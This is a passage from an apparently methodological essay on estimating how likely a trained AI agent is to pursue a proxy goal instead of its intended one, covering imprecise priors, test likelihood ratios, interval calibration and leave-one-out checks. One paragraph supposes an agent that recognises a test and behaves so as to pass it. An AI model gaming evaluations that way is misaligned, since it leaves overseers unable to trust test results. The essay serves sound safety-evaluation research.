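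A forecaster with a single probability would average over the possible accuracies, get 50%, and ignore the tool. This seems more sensible, although it treats "no idea how accurate" as "accurate half the time". Defenders of ranges answer that each probability in the set updates reasonably and that the disagreement was already present in the opinions about the tool. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that something like dilation also arises in a much broader class of theories.

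If a range starts out too wide, new evidence can also fail to change it, as happened with imperfect labels and near-ignorance. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder treats this as a serious problem for the view that the set representing someone's beliefs should contain every probability function compatible with the evidence.

#### What each side would report

In the running example, a forecaster who accepts the case for precise probabilities would report 48% and state how much particular results would change that figure. A forecaster who accepts the case for ranges would report 37 to 58% without favouring any value in that range. Hill (2018) defends an intermediate proposal, in which decisions depend partly on how confident the decision maker is in their beliefs.

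Honest ranges are harder to reward than honest probabilities. With a suitable scoring rule, a forecaster who believes 60% gets the best expected score by reporting 60%. Several impossibility theorems rule out an equivalent for ranges when the forecaster isn't told how the range will be used. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) avoids this problem by having the decision maker announce the possible ways of turning the range into a decision, such as averaging or planning for the worst, and the probability of each. The score then depends on which one is drawn at random.

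A prior from eight cases is best reported as both a point estimate and a range. A range of 37 to 58% can't settle a decision with a 50% threshold, because it includes values on both sides. But reporting only 48% would hide that the decision depends on a selection ratio nobody has measured.

### When evidence about the agent takes over

The width of such a weak prior can matter if evidence about the agent itself doesn't quickly override it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, bgarfinkel argues that people's priors matter a lot for risks that are hard to analyse, because evidence and arguments can change their views only so much. A commenter on the same post gives the analogy with human evolution almost no weight and would rather study current language models directly.

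By Bayes' rule, a passed test is weaker evidence of the intended goal when the evaluator may have tested for the wrong proxy. Suppose a test is designed to detect a particular proxy goal. Agents with the intended goal pass it 95% of the time, and agents pursuing that proxy pass 5% of the time. A pass is then 19 times as likely from an agent with the intended goal, which is a likelihood ratio of 19. If the evaluator has only a 50% chance of having guessed the right proxy, and agents pursuing a different proxy also pass 95% of the time, a proxy-pursuing agent passes half the time overall and the ratio falls to 1.9.

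| Evidence about the agent | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 37% | From 48% | From 58% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More success on ordinary training levels | 1 | 37% | 48% | 58% |
| One pass, with an even chance of testing the right proxy | 1.9 | 24% | 33% | 42% |
| One pass on a test of the right proxy | 19 | 3% | 5% | 7% |

Strong evidence reduces the disagreement from 21 points to four, while the doubtful test only reduces it to 18. If the agent recognises the test and behaves so as to pass it, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the evaluator has little but the prior to go on. The prior therefore matters most for the agents that are hardest to test.

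The width of the prior doesn't affect how far direct evidence about one agent's goal moves the probability. Beta(7, 3) represents ten times as many cases as Beta(0.7, 0.3), but both start at 70%, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 against the intended goal lowers both to 11%. Results from other agents that share the rate, however, move a wide prior more than a narrow one.

### How often stated intervals contain the truth

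Several widths in the budget, such as the 2 to 10 for selection, are judgements, and people tend to make such ranges too narrow. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports that intervals people are 90% sure of typically contain the true value only 30 to 60% of the time.

Expertise doesn't seem to reduce overconfidence. McKenzie and colleagues asked 92 students at a Californian university and 43 information technology professionals for 90% intervals on 40 questions, half about the university and half about the industry, so each group was expert on one half. The experts' intervals had midpoints closer to the truth but were also narrower. These effects cancelled out, leaving experts and novices about equally overconfident.

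Years of feedback don't guarantee good calibration either. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968, in which the forecasters were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. But Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that professional forecasters' stated uncertainty matches the size of their errors for forecasts up to a year ahead, though not for longer ones. Estimates of a future system's goals are more like the long-range forecasts.

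People may be less overconfident than these figures suggest. *The case for overconfidence is overstated* argues that most interval studies give participants no clear reason to report honest, wide intervals. Rewarding them for being right 90% of the time wouldn't work, because they could give nine intervals from zero to infinity and one that was sure to miss. *Wide of the Mark* finds that when people judged chance events with known odds, their distributions were too wide. For a prior, this supports widening the parts that rest on judgement and leaving the calculated parts unchanged.

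#### Forecasts about AI

In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) made predictions about AI and other risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares some of these predictions with outcomes by 2025. On four measures of AI progress, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Four related outcomes are a small sample, but both groups clearly assigned too little probability to fast progress.

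*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from the experts' own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between them. A prior that includes only its author's uncertainty could therefore leave out a large part of the variation.

#### What improves intervals

Asking for the two ends of the interval separately helps. A post written with Mandelkern cites a study in which 80% intervals contained the truth 39% of the time when people gave a range and 57% when they estimated each bound separately. For the selection ratio, this means asking "What value are you 95% sure it exceeds?" and later "What value are you 95% sure it stays below?"

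Training may also help. McKenzie and colleagues describe a study of auditors who received detailed training in probability distributions and a chance to revise their answers. Their 98% intervals for account balances contained the true value 93% of the time, but the study had no control group. There is stronger evidence for combining people's forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasters by about one standard deviation.

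An analyst working alone can widen the range by a fixed factor. If someone's 90% intervals contain the truth half the time and their errors follow a bell curve, the intervals should be about 2.4 times as wide (1.645/0.674). Applying this to the selection ratio on a logarithmic scale widens the range from 2–10 to 0.6–32. The corrected share of proxy cases would then lie between 9% and 83%, instead of 23% and 60%. This may be too pessimistic, but the wider range includes the ratio of 31 from the comparison of Registered Reports with standard papers.

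### Predicting each case from the others

Without new agents to test, the obvious way to check a prior is to leave out each documented case in turn, predict it from the other seven and score the prediction. If the missing case is a proxy case, five of the other seven are too, so Laplace's rule gives a 6/9, or 67%, probability of a proxy case. If it is an intended case, six of the other seven are proxy cases, and that probability rises to 7/9, or 78%. The table gives each method's Brier score (the average squared error, so lower is better).

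| Method | Prediction for each proxy case | Prediction for each intended case | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| Raw share | 71% | 86% | 0.245 |
| Jeffreys prior | 69% | 81% | 0.238 |
| Laplace's rule | 67% | 78% | 0.235 |
| Ten imaginary cases, half of them proxy | 59% | 65% | 0.232 |
| Laplace's rule, separately for setups with and without separating situations | 86% | 33% | 0.043 |

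The first five methods are nearly tied, and all but the first assign a higher probability of pursuing a proxy to the agents that pursued the intended goal than to those that pursued a proxy. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) shows that leaving out one case causes this reversal, because removing a case always shifts the average of the rest in the opposite direction. Here the average proxy rate is 1/(N − 1), or 14 percentage points, higher when an intended case is left out than when a proxy case is. Any method that predicts the average of the remaining cases will therefore rank the cases exactly backwards.

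Their remedy is to remove a second case, chosen at random from those with the opposite label to the first. This always leaves five proxy cases and one intended case, so Laplace's rule always gives 75%. The Brier score improves to 0.188, the best any constant prediction could achieve on these eight cases, but only because 75% happens to be the share of proxy cases among them. The correction therefore removes the backwards ranking but doesn't show that Laplace's rule predicts well.

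The impressive score in the last row of the table adds almost nothing to the evidence for the feature used there. Whoever chose separating situations as the feature had already seen all eight outcomes, so the "left-out" case influenced the method.

Ranges need a different check. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls a series of ranges calibrated if the number of events that occur lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. For the eight left-out cases, Walley's model with s = 2 gives sums of 4.7 and 6.4. Six of the eight were proxy cases, so the model passes. A forecaster who always says "0 to 100%" also passes, so the check has to be combined with a penalty for width.

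#### What eight cases can reveal

Eight outcomes can show that a prior is very wrong. If the true documented rate were 10%, six or more proxy cases out of eight would be almost impossible. If it were 50%, six or more would occur about 14% of the time, so the record can't rule out that rate. A team would need about 45 independent cases to have a good chance of distinguishing a true rate of 50% from a forecast of 70%.

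The eight codes can't show whether the range for a setup's own rate is the right width, because nobody has measured those rates. They also can't show the effect of selection, because the case being predicted was selected in the same way as the others.

Eight setups would be much more useful if a team trained enough agents in each one to measure how often they pursue the intended goal, because it could then check a 90% interval for each setup. Well-calibrated intervals would miss the true rate in three or more of the eight setups only 4% of the time, while intervals that contain the true rate half the time would do so 86% of the time. To discourage very wide intervals, the team could use a score that adds the interval's width to 20 times the distance by which the true rate falls outside it. Lower scores are better. If a setup's true rate is 50%, an interval of 20 to 95% scores 0.75, and one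 of 60 to 80% scores 0.2 + 20 × 0.1, or 2.2.

### Stating the result

A statement of the result should let readers use the probability, see what it rests on and update it without repeating the analysis. For the running example, it could read as follows:

Assuming that this agent acts competently in its first separating test, the probability that it pursues its intended goal there is 52% with a selection ratio of 4, and 42 to 63% with ratios from 2 to 10. These figures start from an even chance of the intended goal, and starting from 80% instead gives about 72%. The share of this setup's runs that yield a proxy-pursuing agent could be anything from under 1% to over 99%, so the result from another agent trained in the same setup would change the estimate considerably. The 52% would rise to about 72% if that agent pursued the intended goal and fall to about 30% if it pursued a proxy. The evidence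 is eight training setups from two papers, coded as six proxy cases and two intended ones, and each counts as half a case because it differs from this agent's setup. The analysis assumes 90% label accuracy and a half-normal (2.0) prior for the between-case spread. Running a range of similar setups and reporting every outcome would improve the estimate most.

The statement gives 52% instead of "about half" because other people may multiply the figure by other numbers, and a rounding error would carry into the result. The rest of the statement makes clear that the second digit isn't reliable. A published version should link to the dated case table and say who coded it.

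A published prior is probably too narrow if it has any of these features:

- Its range shrinks when the researchers run more test episodes or seeds in the same setups.
- It gives a range for the average rate and applies it to one new setup.
- It estimates the between-case spread from one outcome per setup, or sets it to zero without giving a reason.
- It assumes no selection, although most of the cases come from papers written to demonstrate the failure.
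- Recoding one doubtful case would move the estimate outside the stated range.
- Its range comes from trying several priors on the same cases, codes and selection ratio.
- It predicts several agents from one setup by multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent.
- Its only validation is a leave-one-out score for features chosen after seeing all the outcomes.
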